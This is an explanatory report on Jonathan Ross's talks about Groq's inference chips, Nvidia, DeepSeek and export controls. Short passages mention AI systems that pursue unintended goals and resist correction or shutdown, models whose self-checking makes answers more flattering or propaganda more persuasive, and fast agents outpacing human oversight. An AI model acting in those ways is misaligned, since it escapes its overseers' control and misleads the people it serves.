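# Jonathan Ross's podcast, conference and television appearances, 2023–2025

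## Who Jonathan Ross is, and how he described Groq's purpose in 2023

Jonathan Ross is a chip designer and entrepreneur who started the work behind Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In 2016 he founded Groq, a Silicon Valley company whose chips run AI models at high speed, and he led it until December 2025, when he moved to Nvidia as part of a licensing deal. (Groq is unrelated to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.) Between 2023 and 2025 Ross set out his views on AI mostly on podcasts, at conferences and on television. Much of what he argued stems from a problem he encountered at Google in the early 2010s, when the company had a working model that it could not afford to use.

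### From Google's speech team to Groq

Ross's job at Google was building test systems for the advertising business, and the chip was a side project. Google's "20% time" policy let engineers spend some of their time on their own ideas, and Ross spent his evenings with the speech recognition team. He told the story, as he often has, in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, a 2024 talk with the investor Chamath Palihapitiya. The speech team had trained a model that transcribed speech better than people could. Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, then gave the leadership a two-slide presentation, with the good news that machine learning worked and the bad news that Google couldn't afford it. By Ross's account, the company would have had to double or triple its data centres worldwide, at a cost of $20 billion to $40 billion, for speech recognition alone.

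Google's own accounts support the lower end of that estimate. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a projection from 2013 (Ross says 2012) that Google's data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Dean gives much the same calculation in Gartenberg's *TPU transformation* (2024), Google's history of the chip. Neither account mentions the slides.

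It is harder to tell how much of the TPU was Ross's own work. Gartenberg does not name him, and credits a team that was already exploring chip designs. The 2017 paper lists him among more than seventy authors. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Jonathan Ross*, says that he designed and implemented the core elements of the first chip. Ross's most detailed account of the beginning, in an interview with Julia Turc called *An endless demand for compute* (2026), is fairly modest. He says the speech team mentioned its problem over lunch in New York, and he moved its model onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. Dean worked out that a purpose-built chip would make more sense at Google's scale. It is probably accurate to say that Ross "started" the TPU. Google designed, built and deployed it in 15 months, and Jouppi and colleagues found that it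 ran trained models 15 to 30 times faster on average than the processors of its day.

Ross then moved to Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects, and joined the Rapid Eval Team, which came up with new ideas and tried them out. He told Palihapitiya that he enjoyed it, but that nothing was reaching production and he wanted to take something from concept to working product again.

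Ross has given two accounts of why he chose to start Groq. Speaking with Palihapitiya, who wrote a cheque before the company legally existed, he gave a commercial reason. He had considered a business in image recognition, but companies were already giving AI software and models away, whereas rivals would need about four years to copy an innovative chip. In Masters of Scale's *With Groq, Jonathan Ross is taking AI inference to new speeds*, a 2025 episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, he recalled that another company had tried to recruit him by arguing that Google should not be the only one with such a chip. He didn't think two owners would be much better than one, and he started to think about access for everyone. The two accounts are compatible, and he mentions the free software in both, but only the second contains anything like a mission.

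### Training, inference and the LPU

The speech model was expensive to run. Training, the computation that builds a model from data, happens before anyone uses the model, so a company can budget for it in advance. Inference, the computation that runs the finished model each time it answers, costs more with every user and every question. Ross and his colleagues at Google called this a "success disaster" because whenever a model became good enough to launch, the computing it needed jumped ten- or twentyfold.

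Inference is also awkward because language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. "You can't produce the hundredth word until you've produced the 99th," Ross said in SiliconANGLE's *Inside Groq's LPU and its impact on generative AI* (November 2023). Processors therefore cannot simply write different parts of the same answer at once, so adding more of them helps less than one might expect.

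For every new token, the hardware also has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), sold mainly by Nvidia. A GPU keeps the parameters in separate memory chips beside the processor. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that moving this data, rather than doing the arithmetic, limits how fast a model writes. For example, the parameters of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, take up about 13.5 gigabytes, and Nvidia's A100 GPU reads 1.6 terabytes a second from its memory. The A100 therefore needs about eight milliseconds per token just to read the parameters, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time.

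The usual remedy is batching, in which the GPU reads the parameters once and applies them to many users' requests together, instead of rereading them for each one.

Groq's chip, the Language Processing Unit (LPU), speeds up the reading of parameters from memory. It has no external memory and keeps the parameters in SRAM, a fast kind of memory on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Groq's *What is a Language Processing Unit?* (2024) gives the speed of this memory as upwards of 80 terabytes a second, against about eight for the memory attached to a GPU. The drawback is that a first-generation LPU holds only 230 megabytes, so a model has to be spread over many chips. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes and would fill about 600 chips, not counting working data.

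Each chip does a small part of the calculation and passes the result to the next, an arrangement both Ross and Groq compare to an assembly line. Because an assembly line stalls if one part is late, Groq's compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the hardware, fixes the order and timing of every operation before anything runs. GPUs determine more of this while running, using caches and other mechanisms that help on average but make the timing of any single step less certain. Ross told Turc that training is like a five-hour meeting, where someone arriving half an hour late does little harm. He contrasted this with a day of fifteen-minute meetings, which works only if everyone arrives exactly on time.

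Ross had wanted to begin with the compiler because every team that used the TPU at Google had somebody optimising its models by hand. Groq spent its first six months on software, and Ross banned whiteboards from the office because people kept drawing chips on them. The work was not originally about language. Groq first called its chip the Tensor Streaming Processor. In January 2024, the trade publication Blocks and Files reported that Groq had renamed it following the boom in generative AI because hardly anyone knows what a tensor is.

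The design lets the LPU work with small batches. In the Turc interview, Ross gave figures for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many specialised sub-networks, or "experts". Each expert is relevant to only some of the requests in a batch, so fewer requests share the work of fetching it. He said a GPU might need a batch of hundreds for the economics to work, while an LPU might need about ten.

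Those two figures show why faster output tends to cost more. In a batch of hundreds, each read of the memory serves hundreds of customers, so the cost per token drops. But a request may have to wait for the batch to fill, and then for the chip to get through everybody's arithmetic before anyone receives the next token. In a batch of ten the wait is short, but only ten customers share the cost of the hardware. The LPU makes small batches affordable by reading memory so quickly, which gives it the advantage when speed matters most. The trade-off remains, though, and Ross told Turc that anyone who wants the lowest possible cost per token should use a GPU with a very large batch and accept that it will be slower.

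An independent test supports the general pattern he described. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B on a single A100 and on a 72-card Groq system.

| | One A100 GPU | 72 Groq cards |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token, one request | about 12–14 ms | about 3 ms |
| Time to first token, prompt of 1,600 tokens | about 0.1 s | about 4 s |
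| Tokens per second, one request | 73–84 | 328–336 |
| Tokens per second, 32 requests at once | 553–2,144 | not supported |

For a single user, the Groq system generated text about four times as fast as the GPU. The GPU produced more text in total once it was serving more than four requests at the same time. It was also much faster at processing the prompt, because a GPU can process the whole prompt at once, while the Groq program processed it token by token.

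In November 2023 Ross was claiming much more than a fourfold gain. "We're actually 10 times faster, 10 times cheaper, 10 times lower power," he told SiliconANGLE. The test can't confirm or rule that out, because it used an older GPU and a small model and didn't measure price or electricity use. Groq (2023) also reported high speeds on a larger model that month, announcing more than 300 tokens per second for each user on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Still, using 72 cards against one GPU makes a tenfold saving seem less likely, and greater speed, which Ross tended to mention together with lower cost, doesn't establish that saving.

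### The Supercloud 5 interview

On 30 November 2023, Lisa Martin and Savannah Peterson interviewed Ross for the livestream channel theCUBE at Supercloud 5, an industry event subtitled "The Battle for AI Supremacy". He spent part of the interview making the case for his product. "Inference is when you make money. Training is when you spend money," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inference vs. training* (2023). He compared training to compiling software and inference to deploying it. Ross had a direct commercial interest in this argument, since Groq's business was inference and its whole pitch to customers and investors was that inference mattered.

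Ross's larger theme in late 2023 was human agency, which he said was not inevitable, even if AI may be. He was concerned that some people would use AI to govern or steer others, "in dictatorships, totalitarian regimes, people trying to influence", and said he did not mean that machines would seize power. Groq's mission was to prevent this by making sure that everyone had access to AI and could benefit from it. He added that the company needed to be "essential to the infrastructure" to help guide the outcome.

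Ross also thought people treated AI safety too defensively, as a matter of stopping bad things. He and a safety expert had agreed that morning on the need to "play offense". He proposed that when someone asks a question that is leading toward harm, the AI could reply that the matter has more nuance than the question allows and invite the person to think it over. He believed that much of the strife between people comes from missing nuance, and he imagined having some of the smartest people in the room whenever someone was about to do harm. A description of another interview he gave that year, with the programme Future in Review, mentions a similar idea, AI that would moderate exchanges between people by reading their cues with more nuance.

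This is a different worry from the one that many AI safety researchers have in mind when they talk about losing control. Their concern is a system that pursues goals nobody intended and that people cannot correct or switch off, whoever happens to own it. In Ross's scenario the system does what its operator wants, and the operator is the problem. The distinction matters for the remedy. Wide access is at least a relevant answer to a monopoly, because it puts the same tool in more hands. Against a system that no one can control it does nothing, and it might mean more copies of that system in more places. (Ross later stretched the phrase further. By the time of the *Pioneers of AI* episode in 2025, preserving human agency meant that people should keep making their important decisions themselves instead of passing them to AI. He was still "less worried about AI taking over".)

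The remedy has gaps even on its own terms. "Everyone" includes dictatorships and the people trying to influence others. If AI gets cheaper for everyone, a government that wants to read its citizens' messages or flood them with propaganda can do more of both. It already has police and control of the networks, which its citizens don't have, and it can decide whether they get access to AI at all. Ross may have thought that a population with good AI would be harder to deceive. That is a reasonable hope, but the published account of the interview contains no argument for it.

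Playing offense has a related difficulty. An AI that talks people round when their thinking goes wrong is itself influencing them, and somebody has to decide what counts as wrong. A ministry of information could describe its own chatbot in the same words Ross used. It also wasn't obvious that Groq would be the one deciding, since it ran models that other companies had trained, such as Meta's Llama, and its chips don't determine what a model answers. Groq's power lay instead in choosing whom to supply, and the published account gives no rule for that choice. The question arose in practice in Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, where Ross said in the 2025 episode that Groq had got almost 20,000 chips running within 51 days of signing a contract. He described their use as mostly commercial, with traffic coming from all over the world.

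## 2024: speed demonstrations, conference stages and founder interviews

At the start of 2024, hardly anyone outside the chip industry had seen Groq's hardware at work. In February the company put a public chatbot on its website, running open models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Ross then had his staff make it the homepage. According to Tom's Guide's *Meet Groq*, he wanted only the chat, with no marketing pages. One weekend in mid-February, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company HyperWrite, posted on X about how fast the chatbot was. Ross estimated in VentureBeat's *AI chip race* (2024) that more than 3,000 people asked Groq for access within 24 hours. He later told Goldman (2024), in *Nvidia challenger Groq just raised $640 million for its AI chips*, that the viral moment was "100% a game changer".

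Groq (2024) announced on 13 February that the benchmarking service Artificial Analysis had measured its version of Llama 2 70B at 241 tokens per second. *Groq elevates AI processing speeds with advanced chips* reports that the same service measured Microsoft's Azure at around 18. Groq ran Mistral's Mixtral model at about 480, and has since served newer models at more than 1,000. The thirteenfold gap with Azure was between two cloud services, though, and Azure may have been using larger batches to save money. The benchmark measured the speed customers received, but gave little indication of what it cost to provide. Critics objected almost at once that Groq needed so many chips per user that the service might prove too expensive beyond the demo stage, according to Best of AI's *The Mindblowing Experience of a Chatbot That Answers Instantly* (2024), a summary of a Wired article.

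On 14 February, a few days before Shumer's post, Ross demonstrated a talking version live on CNN (2024) in an interview with Becky Anderson from the World Governments Summit in Dubai. The chatbot kept up when Anderson repeatedly interrupted it, but when she asked for a very short Valentine's Day poem, it wished her a lovely day instead. Ross conceded that the model was not quite as good as OpenAI's, but thought the natural pace made up for a lot. "I feel as if I'm talking to a human being. It's worrying me," Anderson said, before asking how worried other chipmakers were. Ross answered only the question about chipmakers.

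Speaking to VentureBeat from a Paris hotel the week after Shumer's post, Ross said Groq would probably be the infrastructure that most startups used by the end of the year. He also admitted that Groq wasn't charging anyone yet because it had no billing system. Discussing reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted up to $7 trillion for a chip project, he said Groq could do it for $700 billion. On 6 March he appeared on the main stage at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, in a session listed in the programme as "Executive Insights: Navigating AI's influence and discourse".

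### The comparison with Nvidia

Ross made his most detailed case against Nvidia that spring in *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*, a talk with his early investor Chamath Palihapitiya. The talk probably dates from April, since Palihapitiya places it a few weeks after Nvidia presented its B200 chip.

Ross accepted that Nvidia was the leader in training, but he didn't think it would win inference. Chip designers usually compete over gains of about 15%, he said, and nobody would move to a radically different architecture for that. Groq therefore aimed to be five to ten times better, which made the newest manufacturing processes unnecessary. It used an older one and did without high-bandwidth memory, the fast external memory that GPUs rely on. That also helped with supply because, by Ross's account, Nvidia had bought up the available memory, cables and other components for years ahead.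 To match Groq's response times, Nvidia would have to replace its chip, its networking and four other layers of its system, while keeping the old ones for training. Ross called this "nearly impossible". (Nvidia eventually licensed Groq's design instead.)

Ross also said that Groq produced about 200 tokens per second on a model with 180 billion parameters, while the B200 would produce fewer than 50. A fourfold lead for a single user is consistent with the independent test by Usami and colleagues, although they used an older GPU and a much smaller model. Ross's claim that Groq's total cost per token was about a tenth of a modern GPU's is harder to believe, because he offered no breakdown and later advised Julia Turc to use GPUs when cost matters most.

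Ross said some Nvidia engineers had written to him that they were embarrassed by the company's claim of a thirtyfold improvement for the B200. He took a chart showing up to 50 tokens per second for each user and divided by 30, which would mean the previous chip delivered fewer than two tokens per second. Nothing runs that slowly. But the division only works if the thirtyfold figure refers to each user's speed. It might instead compare total output at a fixed speed, in which case the older chip runs just as fast but serves far fewer people. Ross thought this was absurd too, because it would make the older chip's cost "astronomical". But GPUs do become expensive when they have to answer quickly, which is the main reason to buy an LPU.

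Ross expected inference to grow from about 40% of Nvidia's business to 90% or 95% of the whole market within four or five years, a period that has not yet ended. *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal* (2026) cites a more cautious forecast that inference chips will handle over half of AI workloads by 2030.

At the end Palihapitiya asked what people should think about AI and their fears of it. Ross compared language models to Galileo's telescope, which made people feel small by showing that they weren't at the centre of the universe. In time they found the larger universe beautiful, and he thought they would get used to a larger intelligence in the same way. The comparison addresses hurt pride, but a telescope only shows what is already there, and most fears about AI concern what AI systems will do. In a clip that CNN played after Ross's February interview, for example,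 Altman worried about "very subtle societal misalignments", in which AI systems do great harm without anyone intending it.

### Summer stages and founder interviews

Ross's next host, Daniel Newman of the Six Five Summit, told viewers that he was both an investor in Groq and an adviser to it. Techstrong TV posted the interview on 23 July 2024, but he and Ross probably recorded it in June, since Ross mentions 208,000 developers, fewer than he reported in early July. Ross's new theme was electricity. In Techstrong TV's *Groq Builds the World's Fastest AI Inference Technology*, he argued that buyers should ask how much energy a chip uses per token and pay less attention to its total power. That is a sensible measure, because a machine that draws 3,000 watts and writes 3,000 tokens per second uses one joule per token, while a machine with half the power and a tenth of the output uses five. Ross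 said that Groq's chip used between a third and a tenth of the power of the latest GPUs, and that its 2025 hardware would be at least five times better than that year's GPUs. He seems to have been counting on a new chip. Sacra's *Groq*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, still describes Groq's next generation as planned.

VentureBeat Transform followed in San Francisco from 9 to 11 July, hosted by the publication's chief executive, Matt Marshall. Ross opened with a live demonstration, which Groq later described on its website. He asked the chatbot by voice for a two-day itinerary in Oslo, then had it turn the plan into a table, add Michelin-starred restaurants and move the trip to Paris. The table changed instantly each time, but Groq didn't mention whether the restaurants actually had Michelin stars.

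Ross told Marshall that 280,000 developers had joined in four months, about as fast as any new hardware platform had ever grown. Speaking earlier with Palihapitiya, he had said that Nvidia took seven years to reach 100,000. Signing up for a free web service takes minutes, whereas Nvidia's early developers had to learn to program its chips, so paying customers are a better measure. Ross said in VentureBeat's *Groq claims fastest hardware adoption in history at VB Transform* that Groq had offered to sell its first 50 customers higher usage limits, and that within about 36 hours more than 35 had committed to a year. In August, when Groq raised $640 million, he told Goldman that only a little over 30 customers had paid access, because capacity was short.

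That month Forbes (2024) released a video interview with Ross. He mentions 260,000 developers, so the interview probably took place shortly before Transform. He called compute the "new oil" and explained why speed would matter for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Booking a holiday, for example, means asking questions, comparing flights and trying hotels that turn out to be full. Each step starts only after the previous one finishes, so delays add up. He said one customer with over a billion users had cut such a task from four or five minutes to ten seconds.

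He was less careful with his claim, repeated all year, that every 100 milliseconds saved raises engagement by about 8%. He told Forbes that Groq had cut waiting times from ten seconds to one, "which is 90 compoundings of 8%". Taken literally, that is a thousandfold increase, which is impossible for someone who already uses an app for ten minutes a day. The one case he described to Newman was a story-writing app whose average session went from 18 minutes to 31 when its developer switched from GPT-4 to Llama 3 on Groq. The change of model may also have contributed, although Ross thought Llama 3 was slightly weaker than GPT-4.

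Later that year, or possibly early the next, Ross appeared on the podcast of Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*. They discussed how Groq had nearly collapsed several times, and its mission of preserving human agency. Ross said that the best way for Groq to have a say was "to produce most of the world's AI compute", according to Ries in *Risks, Rewards, and Building the Unicorn Chip Company Taking on Nvidia*. In the same answer, he said he wanted many voices, not control by a few entities. These aims conflict, because a company that supplied most of the world's compute would be the kind of entity he was worried about, unless something outside the company limited whom it could refuse.

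It is unclear whether two other appearances took place in 2024. In *Every. Word. Matters.*, an undated interview with the trade publication EE Times, Ross named "complacency" as the biggest threat to society from technology. He called himself "still a relatively new CEO" and recommended a book published in 2020, so he probably gave the interview in the early 2020s, before the chatbot boom. Masters of Scale's *Groq founder Jonathan Ross* lists his panel at the Fortune Brainstorm AI conference, "What does it take to make AI?", without a date.

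### Can a faster model be more truthful?

Ross usually argued that speed mattered because users are impatient, but he also thought it could improve the answers. In a post on Groq's website he described asking the company's chatbot for names inspired by *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It wrote 545 tokens at 329 per second. The list didn't impress him. He said that a model's first answer is its "stream of consciousness", so he asked the chatbot how it could improve its suggestions. A list of that length takes half a minute at Azure's 18 tokens per second but a little over two seconds at 241, which leaves time for the model to criticise and rewrite its work several times, or to find and remove false statements, before the user sees anything.

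At Google, Ross had seen a program perform better when given more computation. His last project there was moving AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, onto TPUs. He told Palihapitiya that AlphaGo running on 48 TPUs won 99 of 100 games against the same software running on 170 GPUs.

But Go has rules that settle who won. A language model checking its own answer can often compare it only with what it has already learned. It may well catch an arithmetic slip or an overlooked condition, but if it learned the wrong date for a battle, it will probably accept that date every time. Checking can also introduce errors. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a second pass corrects 10 of them but spoils 4 of the 80 good ones. That leaves 14 wrong answers instead of 10. Repeating the check may then achieve very little, because the remaining errors are the ones the model is bad at detecting.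 Speed probably helps more when the model can look something up or run code, since the result doesn't depend on its memory.

At the Six Five Summit, Ross gave another reason for better quality, a number format called TruePoint that he said avoids the small errors of ordinary computer arithmetic. Newman then turned immediately to hallucinations, the false statements that models make with confidence. Hallucinations are a separate problem, because a model can still give a false answer when the chip computes it precisely.

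Self-checking also doesn't determine what goal a model's answers serve. If its training rewarded answers that people like, a second pass may make the answer more likeable. If a government has instructed it to write propaganda, several quick rounds of criticism will make the propaganda more persuasive. This matters for the safety ideas Ross had been putting forward since 2023. He described to the programme Future in Review an AI moderator that would read people's cues during a conversation. It would have to be fast enough to act before the next person speaks, but its speed would not affect whether it moderates fairly. Speed can even make agents harder to control, because a person might catch a mistake during a task that takes five minutes but is unlikely to catch one in a task that takes ten seconds.

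### Half of the world's inference

In his boldest forecast of the year, Ross told Palihapitiya that Groq would deploy 100,000 LPUs by the end of 2024 and 1.5 million by the end of 2025, which would give it "probably about 50% of the inference compute in the world". VentureBeat advertised his Transform session with the claim that over half of the world's inference would run on Groq's chips by the next year. On stage, Ross called this an aim and raised the projected number of chips to 1.7 million. A month later, he told Goldman that he didn't know if Nvidia would even notice the share of the market Groq took.

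The calculation was weak. Ross compared Groq's plans for 2025 with the 500,000 H100 GPUs that Nvidia had deployed in 2023, leaving out any that Nvidia would sell later. In the same answer he mentioned that Meta alone expected to have the equivalent of 650,000 H100s by the end of 2024. He also counted one LPU as at least one H100. Two H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, can hold a model with 70 billion parameters, while the same model needs about 600 LPUs. Those 600 LPUs can serve many users quickly, so memory alone isn't enough to compare the chips, but the difference does show that counting chips is a poor way to measure a share of the world's compute.

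Groq also fell far short of 1.7 million LPUs. In mid-2024 Ross told Forbes that it had over 200 racks running and needed about 1,300 by the end of the year. At 72 LPUs per rack, it had roughly 14,000 running and needed about 94,000. There seems to be no public total for the end of 2025. The largest installation that Sacra describes, in Saudi Arabia, has over 19,000 LPUs, and Groq would have needed almost ninety of that size to reach 1.7 million.

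Groq's revenue supports the same conclusion. Sacra estimates it at $90 million in 2024 and puts annual revenue at about $100 million around the time of the Nvidia deal in December 2025. Groq had projected more than $2 billion for 2025, then cut this to just over $500 million. When reporters asked about the cut, Groq's chief operating officer suggested there might have been a misunderstanding, according to Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round*. Nvidia had taken in $22 billion in a single quarter by early 2024. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how much computing Groq supplied, since it gave a lot away and charged low prices. But even if each dollar bought ten times as much inference from Groq as from a GPU, $100 million would correspond to about $1 billion of GPU services, which is far from half the market.

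Demand doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Groq (2025) reported more than two million developers that September and blamed the missing revenue on a shortage of data centre capacity. Avoiding Nvidia's suppliers had spared Groq one shortage, as Ross predicted, but its chips still needed buildings and power. It isn't clear that more capacity would have made money. According to investor documents cited by Sacra, the cloud business took in just over $40 million in 2025 and spent more than $64 million.

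## January and February 2025: two 20VC interviews on DeepSeek, China and Nvidia

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had put the cost of training the underlying model at under $6 million, and investors began to wonder whether AI needed all the chips they had been paying for. The following Monday Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, reportedly the biggest one-day loss in US history, according to WNYC Studios' *Brooke Talks AI With Ed Zitron*. Two days later the venture capitalist Harry Stebbings released *Deepseek Special* (2025), an interview with Ross, on his podcast 20VC.

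Ross called the release "Sputnik 2.0", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The comparison fits the shock better than the technology. The United States had no satellite when Sputnik launched, whereas OpenAI had offered an early version of o1 since September 2024. DeepSeek also published its model and a paper explaining how it worked, while the Soviet Union did not publish its rocket's design.

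Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, disputed the idea behind the comparison that same month in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling quickly everywhere, and that DeepSeek's base model was about where the trend predicted, close to American models seven to ten months older. He thought the new thing was that a Chinese company had got there first. Amodei competes with DeepSeek, so he had reasons to play it down. But Gregory Allen, a policy researcher, also told Congress that DeepSeek "did not come out of nowhere". Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent years getting more out of its computers for high-speed trading.

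### The $6 million model

Ross explained the training cost as about 2,000 GPUs running for 60 days. That is 2.88 million GPU-hours, or $5.76 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has almost the same numbers: 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, 2.788 million GPU-hours and $5.576 million, also at an assumed $2 an hour.

The arithmetic is correct, but the figure covers less than many people thought. The report says it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and is based on renting the chips. Buying 2,048 of them at, say, $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. The figure is also for V3, the general model that DeepSeek then turned into R1. Stebbings's list of questions for the episode includes whether DeepSeek spent only $6 million "to train R1", which confuses the two models. DeepSeek later put the additional cost of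 R1 at $294,000 in a version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025.

That second step was cheap partly because no person had to mark the model's work. Ross pointed out that DeepSeek used questions whose answers a program can check. In the method the R1 paper describes, the model puts its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, so that a program can compare it with the correct one. If the problem is to write code, the computer runs the code against a set of tests. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of attempt that scored above the average for that problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, attempts like those 4 become more likely and attempts like the other 12 less likely. DeepSeek tried this on its base model without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a hard American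 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

The method needs problems with checkable answers. It helps much less with legal arguments or advice, where a person or another model has to judge how good the answer is.

### Distillation and "theft"

Ross also thought that DeepSeek had got better training data by scraping OpenAI's models. In this technique, called distillation, a company puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. Distillation costs very little compared with building the stronger model. If DeepSeek had bought 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each at OpenAI's o1 price of $60 per million tokens, it would have paid $240,000.

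The same week, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek has denied doing it on purpose. In the material accompanying the *Nature* paper, it said it had trained V3 on ordinary web pages, some of which happened to contain answers written by OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek's own experiments show why the suspicion is reasonable. Its researchers trained one copy of a smaller model, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen, by trial and error on checkable problems, and another copy on answers written by R1. The first scored 47% on the mathematics competition and the second 72.6%. Learning from a stronger model's answers was clearly the better method for a model of that size. But OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected the full reasoning, which it needed most. Distillation may well have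 improved V3's general knowledge and style, but it is a poor explanation for the whole jump in reasoning.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The accusation makes Ross's claim look more plausible than it did in January 2025, but it doesn't show how much of R1 came from OpenAI, because a company's later conduct is weak evidence about a particular model.

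Ross and Stebbings also discussed whether the West would have to copy this sort of "theft" to keep up. The word is contentious because OpenAI sold the answers, and its complaint is that its terms forbid customers to use them to build a competitor. The question is also slightly odd in DeepSeek's case, because American companies could take nearly everything they wanted from it without breaking any rule. DeepSeek published its training method and released R1 under a licence that explicitly lets others distil it.

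### Hosting a Chinese model

Groq had previously kept Chinese models off its service, but it added DeepSeek's. Ross told Stebbings that it did so because Americans were already using DeepSeek's own app, which sends what they type to servers in China, where the Communist Party could get at it. If Groq ran the model on its own chips, he said, people could use it without sending anything to DeepSeek.

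This argument holds for protecting users' data from DeepSeek. A downloaded model is a file of numbers, and it can't send data back to its maker unless the software around it provides a way. (The version that Groq put on its service in January was actually Meta's Llama, retrained on R1's answers, so it was itself a product of distillation.) But moving a model to another country doesn't change what it learned. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested a downloaded copy of R1 and reported in November 2025 that it wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet.

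Ross concluded from R1 that "open always wins", and he advised OpenAI to open its models too. Groq had a stake in this, since every good open model gave it something new to sell.

OpenAI followed the advice in part. Two days after the interview its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open language models, called gpt-oss, its first since 2019. GPT-5, released two days later, was closed. As of December 2026 the strongest models available to the public, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all closed, while the best open ones are Chinese and some months behind.

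So open models have not won on quality. "Always" was also too strong for the history of software, since Linux, which is open, runs most servers, while Apple makes a great deal of money from a closed phone. Ross could reply that a model a few months behind is good enough for most work and much cheaper to run, and that this counts as winning. That may be right, but it is a different claim, and OpenAI would still have little reason to open its best model while customers pay extra for it.

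### Export controls, subsidies and Europe

Ross told Stebbings that US controls on exporting advanced AI chips to China don't work while Chinese companies can rent the same GPUs through the cloud. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that both companies were offering Chinese customers the use of Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which US rules allowed.

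It is less clear that the rental loophole defeats the controls. A customer can lose a rented chip as soon as Washington changes the rule or the provider ends the contract, which is not true of a chip the customer keeps in Hangzhou. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but was the ban on shipping advanced chips. He would hardly have said so if renting were a full substitute. On the day the episode came out, Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*, quoted Toner, a China specialist at Georgetown University, saying that lifting the controls would be a "huge victory" for China. The loophole is as much a reason to write better rules as to give up on them, and Ross's point is compatible with either.

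He also wanted governments to match China's subsidies automatically. This would be faster than waiting for legislation, and a company competing with a subsidised rival might go bankrupt while a legislature debated. It might also deter the subsidies, if Beijing knew they would bring no advantage. But someone would have to measure the subsidies first, and a lot of Chinese support comes as cheap land, loans or electricity, which is hard to quantify. The rule would also let China decide which Western industries received public money. Chipmakers, including Groq, would probably profit from it.

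Ross advised Europe to take more risk. DeepSeek's V3 figures partly support this advice. Mistral, the French AI company, had raised about €1 billion by mid-2024, enough for well over a hundred training runs at DeepSeek's stated price, so a shortage of money for training can't be the only thing that held Europe back. This reasoning doesn't extend to inference, which Ross said cost more than training.

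### Why cheaper models might mean more chips

Investors had sold Nvidia's shares on the theory that efficient models need fewer chips. Stebbings asked Ross about the Jevons paradox, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had cited that week to argue the opposite. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal in total, because steam power had become worth using for more things. Ross thought the paradox applied to AI.

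Ross said that, historically, when compute has become 1,000 times cheaper, people have bought 100,000 times as much of it. Total spending therefore goes up by a factor of 100.

Ross's argument depends on how much purchases grow. If the price falls a thousandfold, purchases have to grow more than a thousandfold for spending to rise. Even if they grew 250-fold, spending would fall by three quarters. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Ross's figures imply an elasticity of about 1.7, and his argument fails if it is below 1.

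That could happen in several ways. People may run out of questions worth asking, or the answers may not improve enough to justify more of them. Buyers may want more compute but lack the electricity to run it. The historical figures are also less helpful than they look, because some of the extra buying in those decades was due to the invention of the personal computer, the web and the smartphone rather than the price of compute. Nor can the pattern go on for ever. Fortune (2026) puts the hyperscalers' expected spending on data centres, chips and other infrastructure at over $700 billion for 2026. A hundred times that is $70 trillion, more than half of everything the world produces in a year.

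So far, though, Ross has been right about the direction of spending. In early 2025, a podcast transcribed by Metacast raised the possibility that DeepSeek had shown heavy spending on data centres to be unnecessary, but the big companies then spent more than ever. This suggests that the investors who sold in January were mistaken. It is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because companies spend on data centres according to the demand they expect, and they may be wrong.

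Ross applied the same reasoning to Stargate, the $500 billion plan for data centres in the United States that OpenAI and its partners had announced at the White House the week before. He thought $500 billion was too little, partly because Google, in his experience, had spent 10 to 20 times as much on inference as on training. At that ratio, a company that trains a model for $6 million should expect to spend $60 million to $120 million running it, so a cheap training run saves only a small part of the total.

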